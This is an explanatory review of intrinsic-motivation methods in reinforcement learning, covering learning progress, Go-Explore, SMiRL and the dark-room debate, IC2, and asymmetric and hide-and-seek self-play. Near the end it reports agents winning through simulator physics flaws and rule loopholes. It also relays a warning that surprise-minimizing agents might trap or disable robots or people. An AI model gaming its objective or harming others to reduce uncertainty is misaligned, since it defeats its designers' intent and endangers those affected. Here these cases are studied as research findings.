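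In a noiseless maze with obstructed doors, APT, which rewards diverse states, succeeded about twice as often as CIG, but that lead disappeared when the researchers added noise. In a noisy button puzzle, simply multiplying disagreement by an episodic bonus worked better than CIG, and the researchers have no clear explanation. CIG's extra computation is negligible for the 15 imagined steps they used, but part of it grows with the cube of the number of steps, so CIG may be impractical for episodes of several hundred steps.

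### Learning progress

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* measures learning progress with two networks. One predicts the next observation. The other predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the difference between the logarithms of the old error and the new one:

r = expected log error before the update − log error now

If the typical error on some event has fallen from 0.10 to 0.05, the agent earns a reward of log 2, or about 0.69. If the event is random static, the typical error doesn't change and the average reward is zero. For a model with normally distributed errors, the researchers prove that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero when the information gain is zero.

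The second network is there because errors on random events vary by chance. If the agent compared the new error with a single earlier one, it would mistake a lucky prediction for learning. *Curiosity-Critic* shows this effect in its grid world, using a version of Schmidhuber's 1991 learning-progress reward that compares against a single sample. The noisy cells kept producing false rewards. The agent's world model ended up much better than with raw prediction error as the reward, but slightly worse on average than with random exploration.

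In a test with handwritten digits, an image of a 0 always led to the same image, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The two-network reward fell to zero for both after about 150 steps. ETD, the episodic distance bonus from the previous section, kept giving a higher reward for the random digits.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* also compares several rewards on Mountain Car, a driving task in which the state is the car's position and velocity. In the noisy version, the agent has an extra action that freezes the car and replaces the observation with random numbers. The researchers divided the possible states into 100 bins and counted how many bins each agent visited.

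| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on inverse-model features, as in ICM | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |

Noise reduced the performance of learning progress the least, but its performance without noise was lower to begin with. With noise, it led ensemble disagreement by only six percentage points, less than the variation between its five runs. The evidence for learning progress is stronger in a 3D maze with 2,176 positions, which the researchers tested without noise, with a wall of static and with noise triggered by an action. Across the three versions, agents rewarded for learning progress visited 1,348 positions on average, about 8% more than agents using the next-best method.

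### Rewarding new kinds of surprise

ICM and RND reduce a prediction error to a single number, its size. Le and colleagues keep the whole error, a list of numbers that records how the prediction differed from what the agent saw. They call this list the surprise and reward the agent when it is unfamiliar. An autoencoder network learns to reproduce past surprises, and the reward is its error in reproducing the current one. A second memory holds up to 128 recent surprises and starts each episode empty, so a surprise that recurs within an episode earns less. Static keeps producing large prediction errors, but the reward for them can fall as the autoencoder learns to reproduce them.

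To test this, the researchers placed agents in a random 3D maze with a red box as the goal and an action that filled the view with static. Adding the surprise memory improved RND's results by about 25% and brought its average return to 0.90. An agent without any intrinsic reward averaged 0.85, and no other intrinsic reward in the test beat that. The memory made static less attractive, but watching it still earned a higher reward than seeing the box. Training on 200 million frames of an Atari game took slightly longer with the memory, at 28 hours 1 minute instead of 26 hours 24 minutes.

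Belikov doubts that a better reward can solve the problem, and argues that every reward based on information has such traps. An agent rewarded for empowerment, for example, can get stuck flipping a switch that has many settings. He proposes limiting the agent's resources instead. Each action would use energy, and an agent low on energy would lose some actions or have noisier controls until it reached a place to recharge. Noisy controls would reduce empowerment, which would give an agent rewarded for it a reason to leave the switch. An agent rewarded for surprise might benefit from noisy controls because they make the results of its actions harder to predict, so taking actions away looks safer for that agent. Belikov presents the idea as a plan for experiments and has no results yet.

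### When danger is new

Novelty seekers often learn to stay alive because losing sends them back to a familiar start. That incentive is weak if losing itself produces many new observations. Suppose a robot gets a novelty reward of 0.1 per step for standing in a familiar pose, while a fall takes it through 20 unfamiliar poses worth 0.5 each. Over those 20 steps, standing earns 2 and falling earns 10. If the robot falls differently each time, the poses stay unfamiliar for longer.

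Berseth and colleagues observed this behavior when they trained ICM and RND agents for comparison with their surprise minimizer. The simulated humanoids jumped off a cliff and a pedestal and rolled around on a treadmill, which increased the number and variety of their falls. In *Tetris*, the agents made a growing number of distinct block patterns instead of clearing rows, and their scores fell as training continued. In two VizDoom tests with enemies that throw fireballs, they also did worse over time.

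The researchers chose these environments for their instability, which puts novelty seekers at a disadvantage. But Fickinger and colleagues report that seeking novelty can also get agents killed in ordinary Atari games, including *Freeway* and *Space Invaders*.

Cutting off the novelty reward at death would make the agent more careful, but it would also discourage exploration, which the designers of RND wanted to avoid. Surprise novelty may help too. Le and colleagues tested it on a MiniGrid task in which the agent has to cross a room containing lava. An agent without an intrinsic reward had an average return of 0.78. Adding RND lowered this to 0.25 and adding ICM lowered it to 0.56, because the agents were drawn to hard-to-predict places near the lava and died there. Adding the surprise memory raised the returns to 0.71 for RND and 0.85 for ICM. Only the ICM version did better than the agent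 without an intrinsic reward, so on this task most of the benefit came from undoing harm that the novelty reward had caused.

### When the reward runs out

As a novelty reward fades with familiarity, a task reward, if there is one, can still guide the agent. Fickinger and colleagues trained random network distillation (RND) agents without a task reward. In several games, the agents' scores fell later in training, which the researchers attribute to the shrinking novelty reward.

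*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes intrinsic reward as a resource that the agent consumes. Detachment occurs when the agent loses track of a place where some of that reward remains. Suppose an agent starts each episode between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, then wanders by chance into the east maze and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the west maze still holds plenty of reward, but the agent has already used up the reward on the way there. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 that is 200 steps away adds only 0.13 to the discounted return.

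The agent may also forget that the bonus is there. Aubret and colleagues attribute detachment to distant rewards combined with catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier learning as it trains on new data. A large store of old experience could prevent the forgetting, but Ecoffet and colleagues warn that very large stores make training unstable. Another option is to restore the reward over time. The episodic bonus in Never Give Up does this at the start of every episode, which keeps the agent exploring. But Ecoffet and colleagues note that an agent whose rewards return can repeat the same cycle of exploring and forgetting.

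### When the agent can't get back

Even an agent that remembers a promising place may fail to reach it again. Most agents explore by adding random actions to their policy throughout the episode, including on the way to places they already know. Ecoffet and colleagues call the resulting failure derailment. Suppose 5% of actions are random and any random action ruins the route. The agent then completes a 20-step route 36% of the time and a 100-step route only 0.6% of the time. Reducing random actions to 1% raises the success rate on the 100-step route to 37%, but the agent then explores much less when it arrives.

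In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) tested the problem with a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. An agent with a count bonus earned intrinsic rewards for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. It found no task reward in a billion frames, which the researchers attribute to derailment.

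The Go-Explore method separates returning from exploring. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and the actions that led there. To keep the archive manageable, it shrinks each game screen to a small, coarse image and treats screens with the same image as one cell. It picks a cell, returns to it without any random actions, explores from there, and adds any new cells to the archive. The archive prevents detachment, and the exact return prevents derailment. On the robot task, Go-Explore found successful routes to all four shelves with a fiftieth of the frames the count-based agent had used. Policies trained on those routes succeeded in 99% of trials.

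In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the final policy averaged 43,791 points, about four times the previous best. When the researchers defined cells by the player's room, position, level and keys instead of by the shrunken image, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

Like Mhammedi and Cohan's search, the main version depends on loading saved states of a simulator. It also needs a second phase of training, because a stored list of actions fails as soon as the game responds differently. Another version doesn't need saved states because it trains a policy to travel back to the chosen cell. Neither version has a specific defense against noise, so a television that keeps changing channels could fill the archive with new cells.

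## What does an agent do when it is rewarded for avoiding surprise?

The idea of rewarding an agent for avoiding surprise comes from neuroscience. Karl Friston's free energy principle holds that living things resist disorder by acting to keep their surprise low, as *Waking and dreaming consciousness* (2012) explains. The surprise is relative to the organism's own model of the world. A brain generally can't compute surprise directly, so the theory has it minimize free energy, a quantity that is never lower than surprise. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) gives the formula

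F = KL( q(s) ‖ p(s | o) ) − log p(o)

Here o is what the organism senses, q(s) is its guess about the hidden causes, and p(s | o) is what its model implies about those causes. The last term, −log p(o), is the surprise. Suppose the surprise is 3 bits and the guess is off by 0.5 bits, so the free energy is 3.5 bits. Better perception can improve the guess and lower the free energy to 3 bits. To lower it further, the organism has to revise its model or act to change what it senses.

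Berseth and colleagues drew on this principle when they designed SMiRL, whose agent needs no score from the game.

### How SMiRL works

Each episode begins with an empty record of states. The program then repeats three steps:

1. The policy chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state s.
2. The density model, fitted to the record so far, gives the new state a probability p(s), and the agent receives log p(s) as its reward.
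3. The program adds the state to the record and refits the model.

After collecting several episodes, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy.

The density model can be very simple. In *Tetris*, Berseth and colleagues used a board of 4 by 10 cells and pieces made of three squares. For each cell, the model stores the share of steps so far in which the cell was full. The reward is the sum of the log-probabilities of all 40 cells. If each cell was full in 10% of the steps, an empty board gives a reward of 40 × ln 0.9, or −4.2, while a board with ten full cells gives −26.2. For the simulated robots, the model fits a normal distribution to each joint rotation and velocity, so a pose close to the episode's average gives a higher reward than an unusual one.

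Since average surprise is never lower than state entropy, the reward also limits entropy. Over an episode,

Σ H(sₜ) ≤ −Σ E[ log p(sₜ) ]

The right-hand side is the negative of the agent's expected total reward, so increasing that reward lowers an upper bound on the entropy of the agent's states.

The policy also needs the model's parameters as input. Suppose an agent is in the kitchen after ten steps. If it spent nine of them there, another step in the kitchen earns −0.15 (in bits). If it spent only one there, the same step earns −3.32. A policy that receives only the current room has the same input in both cases, so the reward for staying appears to change arbitrarily. SMiRL gives the policy the current state, the model's parameters and the number of steps so far. Given all three, the reward follows a fixed rule, as standard algorithms assume. The step count is included because it determines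 how much one more observation will change the model. A new state makes up a tenth of the record at step 10 but only a hundredth at step 100.

For some tasks, the researchers first compressed the states with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns a short code for each state, and measured surprise on the codes. This network trains across episodes, so the reward changes as the network learns. The changes caused no visible harm, and agents learned faster in one *Doom* task and two of the robot tasks.

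### Why the environment has to be unstable

In a static world, a surprise minimizer can avoid surprise by doing nothing, like the one in Hugessen and colleagues' maze. This doesn't work in an unstable environment such as *Tetris*, where the pieces keep falling and the agent has to complete rows to keep the board familiar. Completing rows is also how a person plays well. A later section covers how Berseth and colleagues measured the instability of different games.

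An unstable environment was not enough by itself to produce skilled play, because the agents could avoid surprise by losing. In VizDoom, they learned to end the episode as soon as possible and return to a familiar starting state. In *Tetris*, an agent could quickly stack its pieces into a single tower, which kept entropy low until the game ended. To prevent this, the researchers made the VizDoom player invulnerable during training, and in *Tetris* they cleared the board after a loss but let the episode and its record continue. The agents' skill therefore depended on both the reward and the removal of easier ways to earn it.

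### What the agents learned to do

Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with ICM, RND and an "oracle" agent trained on the task reward. In *Tetris*, with results averaged over six random seeds, SMiRL agents played almost perfectly after 3,000 epochs and no longer lost games. They did as well as the oracle, whose reward was −1 for losing and 0 otherwise. SMiRL may have had an advantage in learning because its reward gives information about every board, while the oracle's reward only marks losses. The small board and three-square pieces make this game easier than ordinary *Tetris*.

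In the two VizDoom tasks, the researchers measured the damage the player took from fireballs, again over six seeds. SMiRL agents learned to dodge the fireballs, which kept the screen familiar because an exploding fireball is an unusual sight. They were not dodging to play longer, since the player could not die in training.

The robot tasks used a simulated humanoid that moves in two dimensions, with 12 seeds per task. In Cliff, the robot starts out sliding towards an edge at 1 meter per second, and it learned to brace itself against the ground. In Pedestal, it learned to stay on a narrow stand while random forces pushed it and boxes flew at it. In Treadmill, the platform carries the robot backwards, and it learned to jump forward to stay on longer. SMiRL reduced falls in all three tasks. When the researchers let episodes continue after a fall, agents still learned to avoid falling in Cliff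 and Pedestal, but Treadmill became hard to learn.

Balancing tasks may suit this kind of objective in general. In *Structural Plasticity as Active Inference* (2025), a network that reduces its own local prediction errors learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. It did about equally well whether it was punished for failure, given extra punishment for poor performance, or not punished at all. A balanced pole produces steady, predictable input. A fallen pole lying still would also be predictable, but the standard version of this task ends the episode when the pole tips too far.

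Surprise minimization had less effect in a test with a predator. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared real mice with simulated agents that had to cross an arena while a robot hunted them. The mice and the agents reached the goal about equally often, in 86% and 80% of runs. But the mice kept to the walls and waited near the entrance, while the agents ran almost straight to the goal. Adding a SMiRL-style reward barely changed the agents' routes.

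This is weak evidence against SMiRL, though. Han and colleagues measured surprise by the errors of the agent's world model, not by how often states had occurred, and a straight run can be easy to predict. Their reward formula, −log p, would also reward the agent for surprise, although their text describes a penalty.

### Accepting surprise now to have less later

Berseth and colleagues tested whether an agent would make this trade in HauntedHouse, a grid world where enemies chase the agent. A safe room lies on the far side of the map, behind doors that change position every episode. Looking for the doors raises surprise, but the enemies can't follow the agent into the safe room.

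SMiRL alone did not explore enough to find the room. When the researchers added a count bonus for visiting new locations, the agent learned to search for the doors. It experienced more surprise early in the episode and much less later. The SMiRL reward favors this behavior, but an agent can't learn the value of a safe room it has never reached.

The results were similar in Treadmill, where SMiRL alone did not produce a good walk. Adding a novelty reward gave the robot a better gait that kept it on the platform for longer. In Cliff and Pedestal, where SMiRL already found good policies, the extra reward made no difference. The two rewards can work together because the novelty reward is calculated over all of training and encourages the agent to try new behavior, while SMiRL rewards whichever behavior keeps the current episode predictable.

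### The dark room objection

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, ask why organisms that minimize surprise don't find a dark, silent room and stay there. They direct the question at predictive processing, a family of theories in which the mind's central aim is to reduce its prediction errors. Hunger doesn't easily explain why an organism would leave, because hunger is predictable. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines lying in the room: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". A theory based on prediction error has to explain why correctly predicting hunger would make anyone get up and eat.

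Friston answers that a dark room is surprising to most animals. In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), a three-way dialogue, he distinguishes the entropy of sensations, H(s), from their average surprise under the organism's model m, H(s|m). Evolution and experience have shaped this model, and in most species it does not predict a life in the dark. Darkness is unsurprising to animals that have evolved to live in caves.

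Suppose an animal inherits a model that assigns darkness a probability of 1 in 1,000 and divides the rest equally among ten daylight scenes. The table compares this model with one that a newcomer fits only to its own experience. All figures are in bits.

| Behavior | Entropy of sensations | Average surprise, inherited model | Average surprise, model fitted to own experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dark | 0 | 9.97 | 0 |
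| Move evenly among the ten daylight scenes | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 |

Under the inherited model, the animal does better to leave. Under the fitted model, it does better to stay.

Sun and Firestone accept that this answer gives an agent a reason to leave the room, but they doubt that it explains much. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't linger there, one could equally say that people dance because they predict that they won't stand still. Sun and Firestone compare this with B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that such explanations are either false or flexible enough to fit any behavior.

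Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) replied in *Controlled Optimism* that an organism's body and surroundings give it initial expectations, such as adequate blood sugar, which it holds optimistically enough to act on. Once a theorist has specified the organism and its niche, the theory should predict the rest. Sun and Firestone responded in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020) by imagining a "Homeostatic Room" with a drip and a thermostat to meet every bodily need, which they thought people would still leave. They also argued that appealing to optimism reintroduces desires, since an optimist predicts what they want. A pessimist who expects to drink too much tonight may ask friends to prevent it, which is hard to explain if predictions drive people to fulfil them.

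### An agent that starts without expectations

Friston's answer does not help an agent that learns its model from scratch, even if it works for animals. Thornton, who speaks for information theory in the 2012 dialogue, argues that if an agent's probabilities are just the frequencies of its own sensations, its best policy is to go to the nearest dark room and never move again. SMiRL calculates probabilities in essentially this way. At the start of an episode, nothing in its record makes darkness unusual, and each step in the dark raises the probability it assigns to another. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, reach the same conclusion, noting that a reward without preferences lacks the inherited expectations that Friston's solution relies on.

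Giving the agent initial expectations may not be enough either, if it can revise them. Suppose the inherited model in the table is equivalent to 1,000 past observations, one of darkness and 99.9 of each daylight scene. After 99 steps in the dark, the agent has 100 observations of darkness, so darkness is now more likely under its model than any single daylight scene. The initial expectations can keep the agent out of the room permanently only if they resist evidence.

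Berseth and colleagues gave the agent an expectation by putting a picture of a *Tetris* board into its record before the episode began, using a box pattern in one test and a checkerboard in another. The agent then placed its pieces to imitate the picture. Because a person chose the picture, the agent was pursuing its designer's goal. The researchers make a similar point about many reinforcement learning methods based on Friston's theory, which encode the task reward as a prior expectation. Answering the dark room problem with expectations supplied in this way amounts to giving the agent a task reward.

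Another reply needs no built-in preference for light. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an organism should minimize the free energy it expects over a long future. The formula includes a reward for information, so the organism may leave the room and accept more surprise now to predict better later. Sun and Firestone objected that the length of this future is unspecified. They also pointed out that people replay favorite songs that have little left to teach them.

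For a learning agent, the reply amounts to changing the reward, because log p(s) has no separate term for information. Furutanpey and Dustdar propose one that does:

U = information gain − λ × expected randomness of the next state

Suppose λ is 0.5. A light with an unknown but fixed color might offer one bit of information and no randomness, so U is 1. A coin that the agent knows to be fair offers no information and one bit of randomness, so U is −0.5. A dark room that the agent already understands scores 0. The agent would therefore leave the room to inspect the light but not to watch the coin. Once it has learned everything within reach, no place scores above 0, so it may settle in the dark room or any other predictable place. In practice, the method estimates information gain from visit counts.

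### Giving the agent needs

A designer can also give an agent something like hunger. Homeostatic reinforcement learning rewards an agent for bringing internal quantities closer to fixed set points, as *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) explains. If the agent's needs keep growing, it loses reward by sitting in a dark room. The designer chooses the set points, so this approach also depends on built-in preferences.

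Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested what happens when an agent can satisfy its needs without doing anything useful, much as in the Homeostatic Room. The agents had three needs, which they could relieve by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Each need h lay between 0 and 1, and the total drive was the sum of their squares:

D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

The intrinsic reward at each step was the fall in the drive, D, and solving the task earned a separate reward. All needs started at 0.5, so D started at 0.75. The intrinsic rewards over an episode add up to the starting D minus the final D, so no agent could earn more than 0.75 from its needs.

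Metoyer then gave the agents a button that reset every need to zero. In a MiniGrid task with a key, a locked door and a goal, only 2 of 80 training runs solved the task with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, 0 of 20 runs succeeded with the button and 20 of 20 without it. The agents' choices stayed close to random.

The agent could have earned more reward by solving the task. An agent that never solves it can earn at most 0.75, and Metoyer found solutions that earn more than that on all 200 sampled layouts of each task. In the best solutions, the agent pressed the button once or twice and then finished the task. The learning algorithm failed to find these solutions, so limiting the intrinsic reward was not enough to ensure that the agent solved the task. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each press restored success in every run of the first task.

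The needs did help when there was no button. In one setting of the first task, all 20 runs succeeded with needs and no button, compared with 11 of 20 with the task reward alone and 1 of 20 with needs and a button. But the gain came from rewards that Metoyer tied to useful steps such as picking up the key. Once the comparison accounted for these rewards, the needs gave no exploration benefit.

### When the agent can look away

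An agent with a limited view can avoid surprise by turning to face a wall, even if it has no dark room to hide in. If a monster behind it moves at random among eight positions, the monster's position has 3 bits of entropy, but the agent's view of the wall has none. Friston's theory includes a proof that low entropy in an organism's sensations also limits the entropy of the world's hidden states. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, point out that the proof assumes a smooth one-to-one mapping between states and sensations, which fails when anything is out of sight.

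Intrinsic Control via Information Capture (IC2) measures entropy in the agent's beliefs about the world. A learned model tracks where things might be, including things the agent can't currently see. IC2 also averages these beliefs over the episode, with the aim of keeping the entropy of the average low.

Suppose one particle moves at random among four cells, and the agent can freeze the particle by touching it. The figures below give the entropy in bits after the agent has settled into each behavior.

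| Behavior | What the agent sees | Belief at each moment | Belief averaged over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face the wall | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Watch the particle | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Freeze the particle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that minimizes surprise only in what it sees can do equally well by facing the wall or freezing the particle, and facing the wall is easier. An agent rewarded only for knowing where the particle is can just watch it. The entropy of the agent's time-averaged belief about the particle's position is low only if the agent freezes the particle.

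The reward that Rhinehart and colleagues used in IC2 is slightly different:

r = −KL( current belief ‖ average belief )

This reward equals the log-probability of the current belief under the average one, plus a bonus for uncertainty in the current belief. The bonus encourages exploration, but it also weakens the argument in the table, because a belief that never changes earns the maximum reward of 0 even if it is completely vague. An agent facing the wall could score as well as one that froze the particle. The case for the bonus therefore depends on how the agents behaved in tests.

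IC2 also needs a second policy that seeks novelty, because hidden particles add nothing to the model's uncertainty if it has never learned that they exist. The researchers trained this policy to visit places where seven versions of the model disagreed. They used its experience to train the model but not the policy that minimized surprise.

IC2 was tested in three environments where moving things could leave the agent's view: a grid with a quiet room and a room full of particles, a VizDoom arena with approaching monsters, and a 3D room with a bouncing box. Each method was run with three seeds and 50 test episodes per seed. SMiRL agents, which used only the current image, tended to hide from the moving objects. Agents rewarded for learning the objects' locations found and watched them but did not stop them. IC2 agents found and froze the particles and the box, and shot the monsters, without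 any task reward.

In the VizDoom arena, the player can only turn left, turn right or shoot. When Rhinehart and colleagues removed the uncertainty bonus, the agent shot the monsters it could see at the start, then turned back and forth to keep watching the area it had just cleared. With the bonus, it usually kept turning in one direction and shot monsters more reliably. This supports the bonus in practice, although the researchers had chosen or built all three environments to contain hidden objects that the agent could control.

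Stopping whatever moves may be undesirable outside a game. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots with this reward might learn to trap or disable one another, because a disabled robot is easier to predict. An agent might do the same to people or animals unless it estimated that cooperating with them would reduce its future uncertainty more.

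## What does competition between policies add to exploration?

An agent rewarded for novelty can run out of reward, and an agent that minimizes surprise can stay where little changes. A learning opponent can keep the task challenging, because each side's progress makes the other's old behavior less successful.

### Alice sets a task and Bob attempts it

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) gave one agent two policies, Alice and Bob, which take turns controlling the same body. Alice acts until it chooses a stop action, which hands control to Bob. In the "repeat" version, the environment resets and Bob has to reach the state where Alice stopped. In the "reverse" version, Bob starts where Alice stopped and has to return to where Alice began. The method therefore needs an environment that the program can reset, or one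 where the agent can undo most of its actions.

The rewards depend only on time:

R_B = −γ t_B

R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

Here t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps Alice and Bob take, and γ is a scaling constant, not the discount factor from earlier sections. If Bob fails, t_B is t_max − t_A, the time Alice left over. The table shows four possible rounds with γ = 0.1 and t_max = 80, the paper's settings for a maze.

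| Task | Alice's steps | Bob's steps | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob matches Alice's time | 5 | 5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Bob succeeds slowly | 10 | 25 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Bob fails a short task | 10 | 70 | 6.0 | −7.0 |
| Bob fails a long task | 30 | 50 | 2.0 | −5.0 |

When Bob fails, Alice earns γ(t_max − 2t_A), so a short task earns more than a long one, and a task of 40 steps or more earns nothing. Alice does best by choosing the quickest task that Bob can't do. Such a task is usually only a little harder than the ones Bob has already mastered, so Bob can soon learn it. Alice's reward for it then falls to zero, and Alice has to find another. The reward doesn't depend on how familiar a state is, so Alice can earn a reward for a state that Bob has seen many times, as long as Bob is still slow to reach it.

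Sukhbaatar and colleagues prove that in a simple enough world, if neither policy in this contest can improve while the other stays fixed, Bob takes the fastest route between any two states. The world must have finitely many states and no randomness, episodes must start all over it, and the agent must be able to reset it or reverse every move. Each policy must be a table with a separate entry for every situation. If Bob took a slower route, one of the policies could still improve. For example, if he took nine steps on a route that needs six, Alice could set that route in six steps and earn 3γ. If she were already earning a reward on some other route, Bob could improve by speeding up there.

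### What Bob learned

The researchers then mixed self-play with episodes in which Bob alone worked for a task reward. In one maze, the agent had to turn on a light, open a door with a switch and walk through to a flag. Bob learned this much faster with self-play than from the task reward alone. In one run they examined closely, Alice at first touched no objects, then set tasks involving one, two and finally three. When they replaced Alice with a random policy, it never used more than one object, and Bob learned more slowly.

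In Mountain Car, self-play did about as well as VIME, which rewards information gain, and SimHash, which rewards rarely visited states. With a simulated worm that swims towards apples and away from bombs, self-play agents earned rewards sooner than agents using either method, but SimHash agents eventually caught up. In the strategy game *StarCraft*, agents had to mine minerals, build a barracks and train as many soldiers as possible. Self-play agents learned faster and reached a higher final score than agents with a count bonus.

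These comparisons count only the episodes with a task reward, not self-play. In one version of the swimming test, self-play made up 75% of all steps. The results therefore show that Bob needed less practice on the task, but not that the agent needed less experience overall.

Self-play also helped only when it resembled the task. The light was always off at the start of the maze task. When the researchers started only 30% of self-play episodes with the light off, the reverse version worked well because Bob often had to turn the light back on, but the repeat version did poorly.

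The proof doesn't cover neural networks that learn in small steps. With such networks, Alice can keep setting one kind of hard task and ignore the rest. In the swimming test, Alice favored one direction, so Bob mostly learned to swim in that direction. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest training several Alices and making their policies differ.

### When Alice's goal is an accident

Alice's reward measures difficulty only if Bob could learn to do what Alice did. Fickinger and colleagues point out that in a random environment, Alice can easily produce a state that Bob can't reproduce.

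Suppose ten lights on a wall each take one of four colors at random at every step, and Bob has to match the whole image. There are 1,048,576 possible images. Alice takes one step and stops. Bob has 79 steps left and almost no chance of seeing the same image, so Alice earns 0.1 × (79 − 1) = 7.8, which is more than she earns for any task in the table. Bob can't improve with practice, so Alice has no reason to set any other task. Her preference for short tasks normally keeps them within Bob's reach, but here it leads her to stop as soon as she reaches a random image.

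Alice also has an incentive to leave the noise running. In Fickinger and colleagues' rooms with flashing lights, agents trained by asymmetric self-play never learned to press the switch that stopped the flashing. The researchers explain that stopping it would make Alice's final state easier to copy.

A designer can prevent the problem by leaving the random parts out of the goal. In the *StarCraft* test, Bob had to match only Alice's minerals and numbers of units and buildings, and in the swimming test he had to match only her final location. But the designer has to know in advance which parts of the environment matter.

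### Six stages of hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues studied competition on a much larger scale in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). One to three hiders and one to three seekers share an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the hiders can prepare while the seekers can't move. At every later step, each hider earns +1 if no seeker can see any hider and −1 otherwise, and each seeker earns the opposite. A perfect round is therefore worth 144 to each agent on one side and −144 to each agent on the other.

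The agents' reward was a task reward because it came from winning or losing the game. The study tests competition as a source of challenges, not a reward for surprise. The agents learned to use boxes and ramps even though they earned nothing for exploring or for touching them.

| Stage | Episodes of training | New behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From early on | Hiders flee and seekers pursue them |
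| Fort building | About 25 million | Hiders lock boxes together or against walls as a shelter |
| Ramp use | About 100 million | Seekers bring a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
| Ramp defense | About 110 million | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the arena |
| Box surfing | About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Surf defense | Later still | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

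The researchers had expected ramp defense to be the last stage. Box surfing works because agents in this simulator can push themselves along even when they are off the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and holds it moves the box too.

Competition alone was not enough to produce all six stages. With one agent on each side, seven boxes of fixed shape and no walls, only two stages appeared. Adding randomly placed walls to the same setup produced all six. Runs with small training batches never reached ramp defense. The network that estimated future reward during training could see the whole arena. When the researchers limited it to what each agent could see, training with the same amount of compute never got past ramp use.

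### How novelty seekers behaved in the same arena

Baker and colleagues also trained agents on count bonuses and RND, with no game to win. They measured how far the agents and boxes moved, as a rough sign of meaningful interaction.

Agents moved themselves and the boxes most when the count covered only the boxes' positions. When the researchers also counted rotation and velocity, or everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, the agents and boxes moved less, especially the boxes. RND did slightly better than counting when both used the full observations. OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, described the novelty seekers' handling of objects as seemingly undirected.

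The number of possible states helps explain the drop. The researchers divided each measurement into 30 bins, so a box's two position coordinates give 900 combinations. Adding one number for rotation and two for velocity raises this to 24.3 million. An agent can then find new states by nudging or turning a box without moving it far.

Baker and colleagues conclude that count bonuses need a person to pick out the interesting measurements, while competition does not. But a person also chose the rules of hide-and-seek, which make shelters useful. Distance moved is also a crude measure of skill, since an agent that has built a good shelter may have little reason to move.

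### Did the skills carry over?

The researchers tested what the hide-and-seek agents had learned by training them further on five new tasks. They compared these agents with agents first trained on a count bonus and with agents that had no earlier training. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking four boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. When building a shelter around a cylinder, they reached the same final reward as the agents with no earlier training but learned a little more slowly. They did slightly worse than the count-bonus agents at remembering how many boxes had disappeared behind each of two walls.

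The result for shelters is surprising, because these agents had built shelters throughout their training. Agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the building tasks as agents from later stages. Memory seems to have carried over better, since agents from the sixth stage did 20% better than agents from the first on the task of locking a box and returning. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network had mixed its skills together in a way that made them hard to reuse. So the six stages are good evidence that competition can produce new strategies, but much weaker evidence that it produces general skills.

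### Winning by breaking the simulator

Some of the winning strategies relied on flaws in the simulated physics. Packt Hub, a technology site, lists several. Hiders exploited collisions between objects to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, hiders took a box and kept running, which is one reason the final game includes a penalty of 10 for going too far outside the arena. Baker and colleagues also count box surfing as an exploit, so the last two of the six stages depended on a flaw in the simulator.

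A variant of the game had a loophole in its rules instead. Hiders had to protect food from seekers, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. But the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Competition rewards any strategy that wins, whether or not the designer anticipated it.

### An opponent that builds the maze

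The arena in hide-and-seek came from a random generator. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained an adversary to design the environment. An adversary that earns a reward whenever the agent fails can simply wall off the goal. Their method, PAIRED, avoids this by adding a second agent, the antagonist, which attempts the same maze as the main agent, the protagonist. The adversary's reward is the difference between their returns, called regret:

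regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

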